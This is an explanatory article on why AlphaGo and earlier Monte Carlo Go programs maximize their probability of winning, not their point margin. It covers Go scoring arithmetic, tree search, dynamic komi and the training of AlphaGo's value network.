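# Why AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead: maximizing the probability of winning in Go

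## Scoring in Go and the half-point win

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, developed by the Google company DeepMind. Between October 2015 and May 2017, it beat the European champion Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol of South Korea, then Ke Jie of China, who was ranked first in the world at the time. AlphaGo was much stronger than Ke. It won all three games of their match, and some months earlier it had won all sixty fast games it played online, including three against Ke. Yet it won the first game of the match by half a point, the smallest winning margin that Go's scoring allows.

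At the press conference after the game, Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, explained that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning rather than its margin, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk," VentureBeat reported. If two moves gave the same probability of winning, AlphaGo did not favor the one that kept five more points, and it would give up those points to make the win slightly more certain. Commentators who judged moves by the points they gained took some of AlphaGo's moves for mistakes.

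Whether they were mistakes depends on what a point is worth in Go, and that depends on how the players count.

### Stones, area and komi

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, called points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an opposing stone, or a group of connected stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is alive, meaning permanently safe from capture, because the opponent can never fill both. The empty points that a player's living stones surround are that player's territory.

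Under Chinese rules, which AlphaGo's formal matches followed, a player's score is the player's area: territory plus the points that the player's own stones occupy. Japanese and Korean rules use a different count, territory minus the stones the player has lost. The relation between the two is simple enough to derive. NRICH, a mathematics site for schools, starts from two facts. A player's area is territory plus safe stones, and every stone a player has put on the board ends up either safe or captured. Put the second into the first, subtract White's total from Black's, and the result is

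area difference = territory difference + (stones Black played − stones White played).

Because the players alternate, the bracket is normally 0 or 1, so the two systems rarely disagree by more than a point.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation. In AlphaGo's matches the komi was 7.5 points, with the half point included to prevent ties. Ke played Black in the half-point game, so AlphaGo, as White, started with 7.5 points.

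A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, which they do when neither sees anything left to gain. They then count the score. A player may also resign at any time, which ends the game without a count. Professionals usually resign a game they consider hopeless.

The endgame is the last phase before the score is counted. By then the fate of the large groups is mostly clear, and the players contest the borders between them, often for only a few points. *Go endgame values with area counting* (2025), a guide to calculating the value of such moves, includes examples worth 2 and 3 points. Points lost on these small moves are the easiest for an onlooker to prove, because they can be added up exactly.

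The British Go Journal's *Glossary Of Go Terms* defines aji as "latent possibilities left behind in a position." A stone that looks dead may still help its owner later if another stone arrives nearby and the two together threaten to escape or to cut something off. A player who is ahead may therefore use a move to remove the opponent's aji, for instance by adding a stone inside territory that already looks secure. Under area scoring, the added stone doesn't change the score by itself, since occupied and empty points in a player's own area count the same. But it uses a turn, so the opponent gets to play first elsewhere and take the points available there.

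### Which margins can occur

The margin is the difference between the players' scores at the end of the game, after komi. Go players write it with the winner's initial, so W+0.5 means White won by half a point and B+1.5 means Black won by one and a half points.

Not every margin is possible. If every point on the board belongs to one player or the other, the two areas add up to 361. Two whole numbers with an odd sum must have an odd difference, so before komi Black can be ahead by 5 or 7 or 9 points but never by 6 or 8. Subtracting 7.5 gives the final results:

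| Black's area | White's area | Difference before komi | Result at komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 179 | 3 | W+4.5 |
| 183 | 178 | 5 | W+2.5 |
| 184 | 177 | 7 | W+0.5 |
| 185 | 176 | 9 | B+1.5 |
| 186 | 175 | 11 | B+3.5 |

White can win by 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on, and Black by 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and so on. Each player's possible margins are two points apart because a single point changing hands moves the margin by two. A half-point win for White (W+0.5) is the narrowest of these results. If one more point had gone to Black instead of White, Black would have won by 1.5 (B+1.5).

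A half-point win sounds closer than it is. A player in the forum thread *Question regarding AGA vs Territory/Area scoring* asked why komi should be 7.5 and not 8 if the difference must be odd. On a full board, both values always give the same winner. At komi 8, the third row becomes a White win by 1 and the fourth a Black win by 1, so the fraction changes only the stated margin.

Territory scoring leads to the same result. The American Go E-Journal considers a game in which Black makes the last move. Black has then played one more stone than White, so the total number of stones is odd. If the players put all captured stones back into the territories, an even number of the board's 361 points remains empty, so the difference between the two territories is also even. If White is behind by 6 before komi, a komi of 7.5 gives White a win by 1.5. American rules then require White to hand over one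 extra stone, so that the territory count agrees with the area count, and this reduces the win to half a point. This result matches the third row of the table, since a territory difference of 6 plus Black's one extra stone is an area difference of 7.

An exception comes from a position called seki, in which two opposing groups stand next to each other, neither has two enclosed spaces of its own, and whoever moves first to capture the other loses the fight. Both sides therefore leave the position alone, both groups live, and the empty points they share belong to nobody. If the number of these neutral points is odd, the two players' areas add up to an even number and the possible winning margins shift by one point, so White can win by 1.5 or 3.5 and Black by 0.5 or 2.5. An even number of neutral points doesn't change the possible margins.

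Area and territory scoring can produce different winners, though they hardly ever do. The thread *Rare case of Territory Scoring and Area Scoring in real pro games* describes a game from the final of the Haifong Cup in Taiwan, in which a seki left one shared point empty. Black was 8 points ahead by area, a margin that would be impossible if every point on the board belonged to one of the players, and would have won by half a point with a komi of 7.5. By territory Black was 6 points ahead, so White would have won by half a point with the 6.5 komi usual under territory scoring. The player who reported the game estimated that such cases occur once in thousands of games, perhaps once in tens of thousands. Even with a seki of this kind, the smallest possible win is half a point.

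AlphaGo's match and self-play results fit this arithmetic. *AlphaGo*, an online catalogue of the program's games, lists W+2.5 for a game against Fan Hui and W+0.5 for one against Ke Jie. The self-play games it lists that went to a count ended W+2.5, B+1.5 and W+0.5. A full board can produce all of these margins at komi 7.5. Of the sixty online games, fourteen went to a count, and five of those have results that a full board cannot produce at that komi (B+4.5, W+5.5 and, three times, W+1.5). The catalogue gives neither the komi nor the scoring system for the online games. Territory scoring, under which margins go up in single points, would account for all five results, so they are not evidence of anything unusual on the board.

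### What a margin leaves out

Most of AlphaGo's games have no final margin because the loser resigned. Of the thirteen formal games against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, eleven ended in resignation, including all five against Lee. As VentureBeat noted, this is why no final score had shown the public before 2017 that the program did not maximize its margin. Of the sixty online games, forty-five ended in resignation and one on time. Players usually resign when they are thirty points behind but play to the end when they are two points behind, so the counted games leave out most of the large wins. Their margins would look narrow even if AlphaGo had played for every point, so they are not good evidence that it habitually won by a little.

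A narrow margin in a counted game is also poor evidence that the game was close. Win probability, which many writers call the win rate, is a program's estimate, from 0 to 1, of its chance of winning from a given position. It often rises with the margin, but a larger lead doesn't always mean a higher chance of winning. If only a few border moves remain, both players can calculate all of them, and White will finish half a point ahead whatever Black does, then White's true chance of winning is 1. If White is instead twenty points ahead but has a large group that might not survive, the win is much less certain.

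Maximizing the two quantities can also lead to different moves. Suppose White is ahead and has two options. The first move keeps all of White's points but leaves some aji behind. White then wins by 10.5 points 95 times in 100, and in the other 5 Black exploits the aji and wins by 19.5. The second move removes most of the danger but lets Black take points elsewhere, so White wins by 2.5 points 99 times in 100 and loses by 19.5 once. On average, the first move leaves White 9 points ahead (0.95 × 10.5 − 0.05 × 19.5) and the second only about 2.3. A player who cares only about winning should still choose the second move, because it cuts the risk of losing from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. The final margin will then very probably make the game look close.

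Go players who do not see or do not believe in the danger would call a move like the second one slack. Nordic Go Dojo's *On the challenges of english go terminology* uses "slack" to translate the Japanese *amai*, which describes a move that does not achieve enough. Japanese players apply the word mainly to moves that secure too little territory. Here, a slack move means one that gains fewer points than the position allows, so it may or may not be a bad move.

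A win by one point counts the same as a win by a hundred, so a slack move, which gives up points, is not necessarily a mistake. Players still have a reason to dislike such moves. A human player cannot reliably estimate the chance of winning but can count points, and a ten-point lead protects against a later misreading. Giving up eight of those points removes most of that protection, which is sound only if the player judges the remaining danger correctly. Similarly, when a program plays a slack move that raises its estimated win probability, the move is good to the extent that the estimate is right.

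Not every slack move makes a win safer. If White is certain to win after either of two moves, by 10.5 points after one and by 0.5 after the other, the win probability is 1 in both cases, and a program that considers only that probability may play either. A risk-reducing move gives up points to raise the probability of winning, while an indifferent move gives up points without changing it. The two can look the same to spectators, who cannot tell them apart from the final score either.

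A game from the same week as the Ke match shows how hard it can be to tell whether AlphaGo gave up points to reduce risk or because they didn't affect its chance of winning. Five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo and fell far behind. Near the end, according to *AlphaGo*, they tried a tricky move in the hope of gaining one or two points, and the program's reply gave them many more, but it was so far ahead that the loss made no difference. The reply doesn't seem to have protected against any real danger, since the professionals would then hardly have seen it as a gift. But the catalogue records no win probabilities for these moves, so the reply may also have removed some small risk. The team resigned after 254 moves, so the game has no final score that includes the points they gained.

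## Monte Carlo Go programs choose wins over points, 1993–2014

Coulom (2007) described the playing style of his Go program in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a talk at a workshop in Japan nearly ten years before AlphaGo's match with Ke. One slide was titled "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot." Crazy Stone had no neural networks, but it chose moves by how often they led to a win, as AlphaGo later did. The first Monte Carlo Go programs had averaged points instead, and their programmers switched to counting wins around 2006.

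### Judging a position by random games

A chess program can look several moves ahead and then judge the position with a formula, for instance by counting the pieces. Nobody had a formula that worked well enough for Go. According to Bouzy's *MCTS for Computer Go*, older Go programs broke the board into local problems, such as whether one side could capture a string of stones, and searched each separately. The results were weak. Most Go positions are unsettled even when no capture is possible, so a program seldom reaches a position where it can stop and count.

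Monte Carlo programs avoid the difficulty by simulating the rest of the game. To value a move, the program makes it on an internal copy of the board and then plays random moves for both sides until the game ends. This fast simulated game is called a rollout. Neither side may fill the enclosed empty spaces that keep its own groups alive, since otherwise both would kill their own stones. At the end hardly any empty points remain, so the program can count the score exactly without judging which groups are safe. It repeats this many times, averages the results, does the same for every other legal move, and plays the move with the best average.

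A single random game, or rollout, reveals almost nothing about a position, but the average of many is informative because a group with little room to escape dies in most of them and a well-connected group survives in most. The error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rollouts. Coulom estimated that a precision of 0.01 requires about 10,000 rollouts for each move.

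Bernd Brügmann wrote a Monte Carlo Go program, Gobble, in 1993, but according to Coulom's slides nobody took it seriously. Bruno Bouzy, Bernard Helmstetter and others in Paris revived the idea in the early 2000s. Brügmann averaged the final score, as did Bouzy and Helmstetter in their 2003 paper, so a move's value was the program's expected winning margin in points.

### Adding a search tree

Random players make poor opponents. If a move threatens a large group and only one reply saves it, a random opponent will seldom find that reply, so the threat looks excellent in the rollouts. More rollouts don't help, because they all contain the same weak opponent. In 2006, Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed that the program should store the opening moves of its rollouts in a tree, together with their results, and use those results to choose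 better moves for both sides. One round of this Monte Carlo tree search has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already stored, choosing at each position mainly those with good results so far for the player whose turn it is.
2. When it reaches a position that the tree doesn't contain, it adds that position.
3. It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
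4. It adds the result to the record of every stored position that the game passed through.

The first step needs a rule for dividing the rollouts between moves that have done well and moves that the program has hardly tried. Many programs used one called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. In the form on Coulom's slides, the program picks the move *i* with the highest value of

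W*ᵢ* / N*ᵢ* + c √(log t / N*ᵢ*)

where N*ᵢ* is the number of rollouts that began with the move, W*ᵢ* is how many of those the player won, t is the number of rollouts for all moves together, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is large for successful moves and the second for neglected ones.

Coulom illustrated the formula with thirty rollouts over three moves. When each move received ten, they won 4, 3 and 9. The formula instead gave the third move fifteen rollouts, of which it won fourteen. When the program also applied the formula to later positions, that move's record fell to 9 wins in 15, as expected once the simulated opponent starts to find good replies. If the rollouts continue long enough, the average approaches the result under best play by both sides.

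### From average score to share of wins

Tree search can use either points or wins. In Coulom's 2006 paper, rollouts still returned the score of the game, and his program Crazy Stone did fairly well on the small 9×9 board. It won an online tournament and 61% of the games in a 100-game match against Bouzy's program Indigo. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won between 25% and 36% of its games, depending on how much time it had.

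MoGo, another program from the Paris area, reached the top of the 9×9 computer rankings in August 2006. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (2007), Wang and Gelly recorded each rollout as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Their only explanation was that this result was "much more robust" than the territory score. Crazy Stone made the same change between Coulom's 2006 paper and his November 2007 talk, in which the program picks the move with the "best winning rate." The change may have come early in that period, since in a 2006 interview reposted by the blog Isegoria, Coulom calls a move good for Black if Black wins more of the random games, although he may only have been simplifying for a general audience.

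The two measures can rank moves differently. Suppose White, with a komi of 7.5, is choosing between an attack and a defensive move, and the program has played ten rollouts after each. The numbers are White's margins, negative where White lost.

| Move | White's margin in ten rollouts | Average | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +40.5, +36.5, +34.5, +30.5, +28.5, +24.5, −3.5, −5.5, −7.5, −9.5 | +16.9 | 6 of 10 |
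| Defense | +8.5, +6.5, +4.5, +4.5, +2.5, +2.5, +2.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 | +3.1 | 9 of 10 |

A program that counts wins defends, whereas one that averages the score would attack. By its own estimate, defending lowers the expected margin by almost 14 points but wins three more games in ten, so defending reduces risk.

The same numbers may illustrate what Wang and Gelly meant by "robust." Suppose that in one of the ten rollouts the attack loses a large group, so White loses by 35.5 points instead of winning by 24.5. The attack's average score drops by 6 points, nearly twice the defensive move's average. Its share of wins drops by only 0.1, the most that one rollout in ten can change it. In random games large groups often live or die by chance, so a few such rollouts can decide which move has the higher average score.

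Counting wins also fits the selection formula, whose mathematical guarantee applies to results between 0 and 1. A program could rescale scores to that range, but on a full board they span more than 700 points, from total defeat to total victory, so one point would be worth less than 0.002 and the formula's second term would easily outweigh it. When a program counts wins, the average result at each position already lies between 0 and 1, and Wang and Gelly noted that programmers usually regard it as the probability of winning.

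It is harder to establish how much strength the change added. In a 2017 forum thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Spight and Novack debated whether such programs should count points instead. Another participant, lightvector, recalled that programmers had found from experience that maximizing wins was better "by far" than maximizing any version of expected points they had tried, but he gave no figures.

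Ratings from the period don't isolate the effect of counting wins, because programmers were improving everything at once. MoGo's first version, with purely random rollouts, was rated 1647 on the 9×9 server. By the time of the paper the program was close to 2200, a difference that means winning about 96 games in 100. But Wang and Gelly attributed the main improvement to small patterns that made the rollouts answer the previous move sensibly. On the full board, Coulom put Crazy Stone at about 30 kyu, a beginner's level, with tree search alone, and at 2 kyu, a strong amateur's, once it also used patterns from human games. He wrote on his website that he had made "a lot of improvements" since the 2006 paper. Still, two leading programs both switched to counting wins, which is indirect evidence that it helped.

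### Narrow wins and the game against Kim Myungwan

When a program that counts wins is ahead, it plays both moves that reduce risk and moves that make no difference to its chance of winning. When it is behind, losing by sixty points is no worse for it than losing by half a point, so it can take risks freely, which explains the second half of Coulom's slide title.

Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan professional, described this behavior after losing to MoGo on August 7, 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, Oregon. MoGo, running on 800 processors of a supercomputer in Europe, received a nine-stone handicap. In a handicap game the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, and nine of them are worth roughly a hundred points. MoGo won by 1.5 points, the American Go E-Journal reported.

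Kim told the journal that once MoGo took the lead, it answered each of his aggressive moves safely, even when this meant sacrificing stones. He said it "didn't try to maximize the win" but chose the surest way to win. Hassabis described AlphaGo in much the same way nine years later.

The 1.5-point margin appears to be correct. The site computer-go.info, which reprints the journal's report and links to the game record, leaves the margin unchanged but corrects another detail. According to the report, MoGo profited from a mistake by Kim in an early exchange. The site calls the move a deliberate overplay, an unsound aggressive move that works only if the opponent answers badly. Professionals often need such moves to catch up in a game with a large handicap.

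Even so, the margin is weak evidence about MoGo's objective. Kim was far stronger than MoGo, which he rated at two or perhaps three dan, and he would have recovered most of a hundred points against any opponent of that strength. His description of how MoGo played is better evidence, since he could judge which of its replies gave up stones for safety. But the journal's report includes none of MoGo's estimates, so MoGo may have rated some of those replies no safer than the alternatives.

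In the faster games from the same event, a large lead did not always last. Kim easily won two of them, in which MoGo had nine and eleven handicap stones, and lost a twelve-stone game by 3.5 points. Less time means fewer rollouts, so MoGo probably played worse in every respect, and nobody can say how much of its lead it lost because it maximized its chance of winning instead of its score.

### Why large leads caused trouble

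Handicap games exposed a weakness in counting wins. With nine extra stones on the board, Black wins nearly all the rollouts whatever move the program tries, so good and bad moves all have values just below 1, an effect called saturation. Althöfer, a mathematician in Jena, quoted Petr Baudiš, a Czech programmer, who said in 2011 that play in positions with an extreme advantage or disadvantage suffers from "poor move selection because of the low signal-to-noise ratio."

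A program that is far ahead needs many more rollouts to tell a good move from a bad one. Suppose the difference between two moves' win rates must be at least twice its statistical error. If one move wins 55% of its rollouts and the other 50%, about 800 rollouts of each are enough. If Black is so far ahead that a ten-point mistake hardly matters, the better move might win 99.2% and the worse one 99.0%, and the program would need about 18,000 rollouts of each. With far fewer, chance largely decides which move it plays.

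Giving up points might do little harm against an opponent of equal strength, since the lead would usually be large enough to absorb the losses. But a professional who gives nine stones is much stronger than the program. The rollouts are played between two equally weak players, so a sixty-point lead looks safe even when a professional could overcome it. The program keeps giving up points until the game is close enough for its share of rollout wins to fall, and by then it is playing an almost even game against a stronger opponent.

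Bill Spight and Mike Novack disagreed about what the share of wins measures. Novack argued that people judge moves by points only because they cannot calculate the probability of winning. Spight answered that programs can't calculate it either. They count how often partly random games end in a win, and that frequency depends on undisclosed assumptions. lightvector agreed, and compared the number from these rollouts to the chance of winning if both players played "weird drunk mid-kyu-level blitz."

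A program that gives away points can lose the game if its estimate is too optimistic. lightvector described Zen and other programs losing this way when they played at about the level of strong amateurs. The program misjudged one part of the board, for instance by treating an endangered group as safe. Its lead was at first large enough to cover the error, but it kept giving up points elsewhere until the error decided the result. Another participant thought Zen had done something similar in 2017, when it played at the level of top professionals. In a game against Park Junghwan, it lost part of its lead and then misjudged some stones at the top of the board. The participant guessed that giving up points had contributed to the loss.

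In lightvector's view, giving up points loses a game only when the program has also misjudged whether it needs them, so these defeats were a reason to improve its judgment rather than to play for points. Better judgment would prevent the same losses and improve the program's play everywhere else, so programmers sensibly spent their time on that. The argument is convincing as advice to programmers, but it is less useful to someone who has to use the program as it is, with errors that nobody has found yet.

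Programs also won handicap games despite this weakness. Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* lists two wins by Crazy Stone against the professional Kaori Aoba in 2008, with eight stones in September and seven in December.

### Dynamic komi

Programmers found a remedy that kept the counting of wins and changed what counted as one. Komi already shifts the score by a fixed number of points. With dynamic komi, the program adds a further shift, which only its own search uses, so that a lopsided game looks close. A version of the algorithm for a program that is ahead goes as follows:

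1. Before searching, the program chooses an offset in points, for instance from the value of the handicap.
2. At the end of each rollout it subtracts the offset from its margin, and it records a win only if the result is still above zero.
3. If the share of recorded wins is well above one half, it raises the offset for the next search. If the share is well below one half, it lowers the offset.
4. As the game approaches its end, it reduces the offset to zero, so that the search again counts real wins.

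Suppose Black is far ahead and is choosing between a good move and a slack one. Black wins all ten rollouts after either move, by 42.5 to 70.5 points after the good one and by 30.5 to 58.5 after the slack one. Both moves have a win share of 1, so the program has no reason to prefer either. With an offset of 50 points, the good move might have seven wins and the slack move only two, so the program plays the good one. A program that is behind can use a negative offset to distinguish between its moves in the same way.

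Baudiš and Gailly listed dynamic komi in *PACHI* as one of three notable original improvements in their open-source Go program Pachi. In his master's thesis, *MCTS se sdílením informací*, Baudiš tested it along with other methods and reported that it improved Pachi's measured performance against other programs. The benefit may not be the same against a strong human, because a professional giving a handicap poses different problems than another program does. Kierulf wrote in *Wishful Thinking* that his program SmartGo also used the technique and that it led to more reasonable moves in handicap games, but this was his judgment of his own program and was not backed by a test.

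Dynamic komi can make a program reject a safe win. With an offset of 50 points, the search records any win by less than 50 as a loss. Suppose one move wins by 44.5 points in all ten rollouts, while another wins by 60.5 in seven and loses the game in three. The program records no wins for the first move and seven for the second, so it chooses the second and takes a 30% risk of losing a game it could have won for certain. Dynamic komi makes the program play for points it would otherwise ignore, but it can also stop the program from giving up points for good reason. The offset therefore has to stay below the lead that the program can safely keep, and that lead is unknown. Changing the offset during a search creates another problem, because the tree then mixes results recorded under different definitions of a win.

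A more cautious remedy still counts a loss as 0 and a win as 1, but adds a very small bonus for points. If the bonus is at most 0.01 per rollout, it decides between moves that win equally often but cannot outweigh a difference of more than one win in a hundred. In Spight and Novack's discussion, a participant called uPWarrior suggested a similar rule: choose the move with the larger margin whenever the difference in win probability is below a small threshold. Both rules would remove most moves that give up points without affecting the chance of winning, while keeping most moves that give up points to reduce risk.

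These remedies depend on the margin in points, which a program can get from a rollout because each rollout ends with a count. Kierulf doubted that dynamic komi would work well for AlphaGo because, as he understood it, the program's value network had learned to identify which player was ahead but not by how many points.

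## What AlphaGo was built to maximize, 2015–2016

Kierulf was right about AlphaGo's value network. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. That version's value network learned only from who had won each game, and the paper states that the program did not use dynamic komi. AlphaGo counted the score at the end of each game, both in training and in the rollouts it played during a match, but it kept only the winner, so the size of a win had no direct effect on its choice of moves.

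### A result without a score

In the paper's notation, the result of a game, z, is +1 for the player who won and −1 for the player who lost. The reward is zero at every step before the end of the game.

AlphaGo's first neural network was a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. It learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, not to win, from about 30 million positions in games played on the KGS Go server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly in games it had not trained on.

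DeepMind then made a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Silver and colleagues described this as adjusting the network towards "the correct goal of winning games." The direction of each adjustment came from z, which recorded only who won, so a move in a half-point win counted for as much as one in a sixty-point win. The retrained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. During matches, however, AlphaGo used the original to suggest moves, and the copy mainly produced games to train the value network.

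### Training the value network

The value network takes a board position and returns one number, v, between −1 and +1. Its inputs describe the stones, the empty points next to them, recent moves, possible captures and whose turn it is, but not how much territory each side has.

At first, DeepMind trained the network on complete games between people. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore built a new set of more than 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself:

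1. The original policy network played both sides up to a randomly chosen point in the game.
2. The program played one legal move completely at random, which made the positions more varied.
3. The retrained policy network played both sides from there to the end, and the program scored the game to find the winner.
4. The position just after the random move went into the training set, together with z.

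With this set, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The small gap is good evidence that the network was no longer memorizing. The errors are harder to interpret as a measure of accuracy because the paper does not state their scale. A comparison on human games is more informative, since the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts at every stage of the game.

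Training by squared error is what turns a set of wins and losses into a probability. Suppose the player to move wins a share p of the games that start from positions the network cannot tell apart. If the network returns v for all of them, its average squared error is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)(−1 − v)²

which is smallest when v = 2p − 1. Solving for p gives p = (1 + v)/2, so a value of 0.9 corresponds to a win probability of 95%. AlphaGo's rule for resigning used the same conversion. It resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, a win probability of 10%.

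Squared error pushes a prediction towards the average of its target. AlphaGo's training targets were only wins and losses, so it estimated the probability of winning. If DeepMind had used the margin as the target, the same procedure would have produced a network that estimates the average margin.

The value network was also trained only for a komi of 7.5, so DeepMind kept that komi and used an unusual handicap system when AlphaGo gave other programs a handicap in tests. The paper doesn't explain why AlphaGo didn't use dynamic komi, but this limitation would have made it awkward, because the program could have adjusted the score of a rollout but not the komi assumed in the value network's estimate.

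### From values to a move

AlphaGo used the same kind of Monte Carlo tree search as the earlier Go programs, with its two neural networks built in. For each move *a* in a stored position *s*, the tree holds the prior probability P(*s*,*a*) from the policy network, the number of visits N(*s*,*a*) and the average value Q(*s*,*a*) of the evaluations that followed the move. At each step through the tree, the program follows the move with the highest Q(*s*,*a*) + u(*s*,*a*). Like the second term of the UCT formula, u favors neglected moves, but it also depends on the prior:

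u(*s*,*a*) = c · P(*s*,*a*) · √(visits to all moves in *s*) / (1 + N(*s*,*a*))

The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. Early in a search, u is large for moves the policy network rates as probable, so the program starts with moves a strong amateur might play. As the program visits a move more often, the move's u shrinks and Q has more influence on the choice.

When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the value network returns v for the position there, and a rollout from the same position returns z. The program combines them into V = (1 − λ)v + λz and includes V in the average Q of every move that led to the position. DeepMind weighted the two equally by setting λ to 0.5. In its tests, the combined version won 99% of its games against a version that used only the value network and 95% against one that used only rollouts. Both parts measure the chance of winning, so the combined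 value does not include the margin of victory.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is usually also the move with the highest Q, because the search keeps returning to moves with high values. If the two differ, the program searches for longer. Silver and colleagues chose the number of visits over Q because a move with few visits can have a high Q by luck, and the number of visits is less sensitive to such outliers.

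### What AlphaGo Zero changed

DeepMind rebuilt much of the program over the next two years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, and summarizes the earlier versions.

| Version | Opponents | How it learned to judge positions | Rollouts in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | From games the policy network played against itself | Yes |
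| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | From fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, repeated several times | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Professionals online, January 2017 | By AlphaGo Zero's method, after a start on human games | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | Earlier versions of AlphaGo | From its own games only, starting with random play | No |

AlphaGo Zero has one network that returns both the move probabilities and v. Its only inputs are the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee, and after longer training it beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11.

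The result of a game was still +1 or −1. AlphaGo Zero's training minimizes the quantity

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where **p** is the list of move probabilities from the network, **π** is the list of probabilities that the search produced from its visit counts, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term is the squared error that AlphaGo had used since 2015. The second trains the network to suggest the moves that the search visited most. The third keeps the numbers in θ small, which helps to prevent memorizing (its c is a different constant from the one in the search). No term contains the score.

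DeepMind stated the objective most plainly in a paper about its next program, AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) says that AlphaGo Zero "estimates and optimises the probability of winning." AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi, maximizes the expected result instead, to account for draws. Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws, so the two objectives lead to the same choices there.

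The AlphaZero paper also suggests that having only two possible results may make it easier to train a network for Go. That would be a practical reason to ignore the margin of victory, but the paper doesn't test the idea. None of DeepMind's three papers compares AlphaGo with a version that learned from points, so they don't show whether the win-or-loss target made the program stronger.

### What a win probability means in a game without chance

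Go has no dice and no hidden cards. If both players played perfectly, the position on the board would already determine the winner. The 2016 paper writes this as an optimal value function, v\*. For a finished game, v\* is the result z. For any other position *s*, it is

v\*(*s*) = max over all moves *a* of −v\*(the position after *a*)

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, and a position won for one player is lost for the other. Every finished game has the value +1 or −1, and taking maxima and changing signs cannot produce any number in between, so a perfect player's win probability would always be 0 or 1.

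Nobody can calculate v\* for a full board. Silver and colleagues estimated that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives around 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences. AlphaGo's value network instead approximated the average result when both players follow a particular policy. In 2015, that policy was the retrained policy network. It picked moves at random according to the probabilities it assigned them, so the same position could lead to a win in one game and a loss in the next.

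A 95% win probability from the value network therefore means that a player would win about 95 games in 100 if two copies of that policy network played on from similar positions. In the other 5, the copy that was ahead would make an error it couldn't recover from. If the position is lost under perfect play, the 95 wins depend on errors instead. Older programs made the same kind of estimate from the share of rollouts that ended in a win, but the players in those rollouts were much weaker.

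The search brings the estimate closer to v\* because it looks for good replies to each move before averaging the results. After a search of realistic length, the estimate still contains some error.

AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning as if its opponent were a copy of itself, even when it played Fan Hui. Against a weaker player, it could therefore give up points to prevent a comeback that only a copy of AlphaGo would have managed. The estimate was also unreliable wherever all the copies made the same mistake. If neither side found a strong move in the training games, there were no losses to teach the network that the move was a threat.

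### Giving up points to reduce risk

A simple model shows how the same objective can lead to two kinds of moves that lose points. The model does not come from DeepMind's papers, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose White's final margin follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around an average lead μ. The standard deviation σ measures how far the margin typically ends up from that average. In a game without chance, this spread comes from the errors that both players may still make. White wins if the margin is above zero, and the probability of that is

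win probability = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity ends up less than x standard deviations above its average. Plotted against the lead, it forms an S-shaped curve. (SAI, a later Go program, relates points to win probability with a similar curve, a sigmoid.) The last column of the table shows what happens if White's average lead is one point smaller.

| Situation | Average lead μ | Standard deviation σ | Win probability | With one point less |
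|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even game | 0 | 6 | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| White ahead, complicated position | 10 | 6 | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| White ahead, simplified position | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Endgame, larger lead | 8.5 | 0.5 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| Endgame, smaller lead | 2.5 | 0.5 | over 99.9999% | 99.87% |

In an even game, gaining one point raises the probability of winning by more than six percentage points. A program that maximizes its chance of winning will therefore strongly favor moves that gain it, even though its objective does not include points.

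Suppose White is ahead and must choose between two moves. One keeps the position complicated, with an average lead of 10 points and a standard deviation of 6. The other settles the fighting and leaves an average lead of 4 points with a standard deviation of 2. The second, less risky move gives up six points on average but raises the win probability from 95.2% to 97.7%, so AlphaGo should play it.

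A program should give up only a limited number of points for safety. The win probability depends on the ratio μ/σ, which is about 1.67 for the complicated position. With a standard deviation of 2, the simpler position has the same ratio at a lead of about 3.3 points, so White can give up at most 6.7 points for this reduction in risk. If the simplifying move left an average lead of only 3, the win probability would drop to 93.3%, and White should keep the complications.

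The win probability for a given lead depends on how well the imagined players play. Suppose White leads by 4 points in a position where the final margin would have a standard deviation of 6 points between weak players and 2 points between strong ones. White's win probability is 75% with the weak players and 97.7% with the strong ones. AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from games played by the whole program, including the search, so the players were stronger than those in AlphaGo Fan's training games. On this model, AlphaGo Lee should have rated a small lead as a nearly certain win earlier in the game than AlphaGo Fan did. The papers don't report win probabilities by lead, which would be needed to check this directly.

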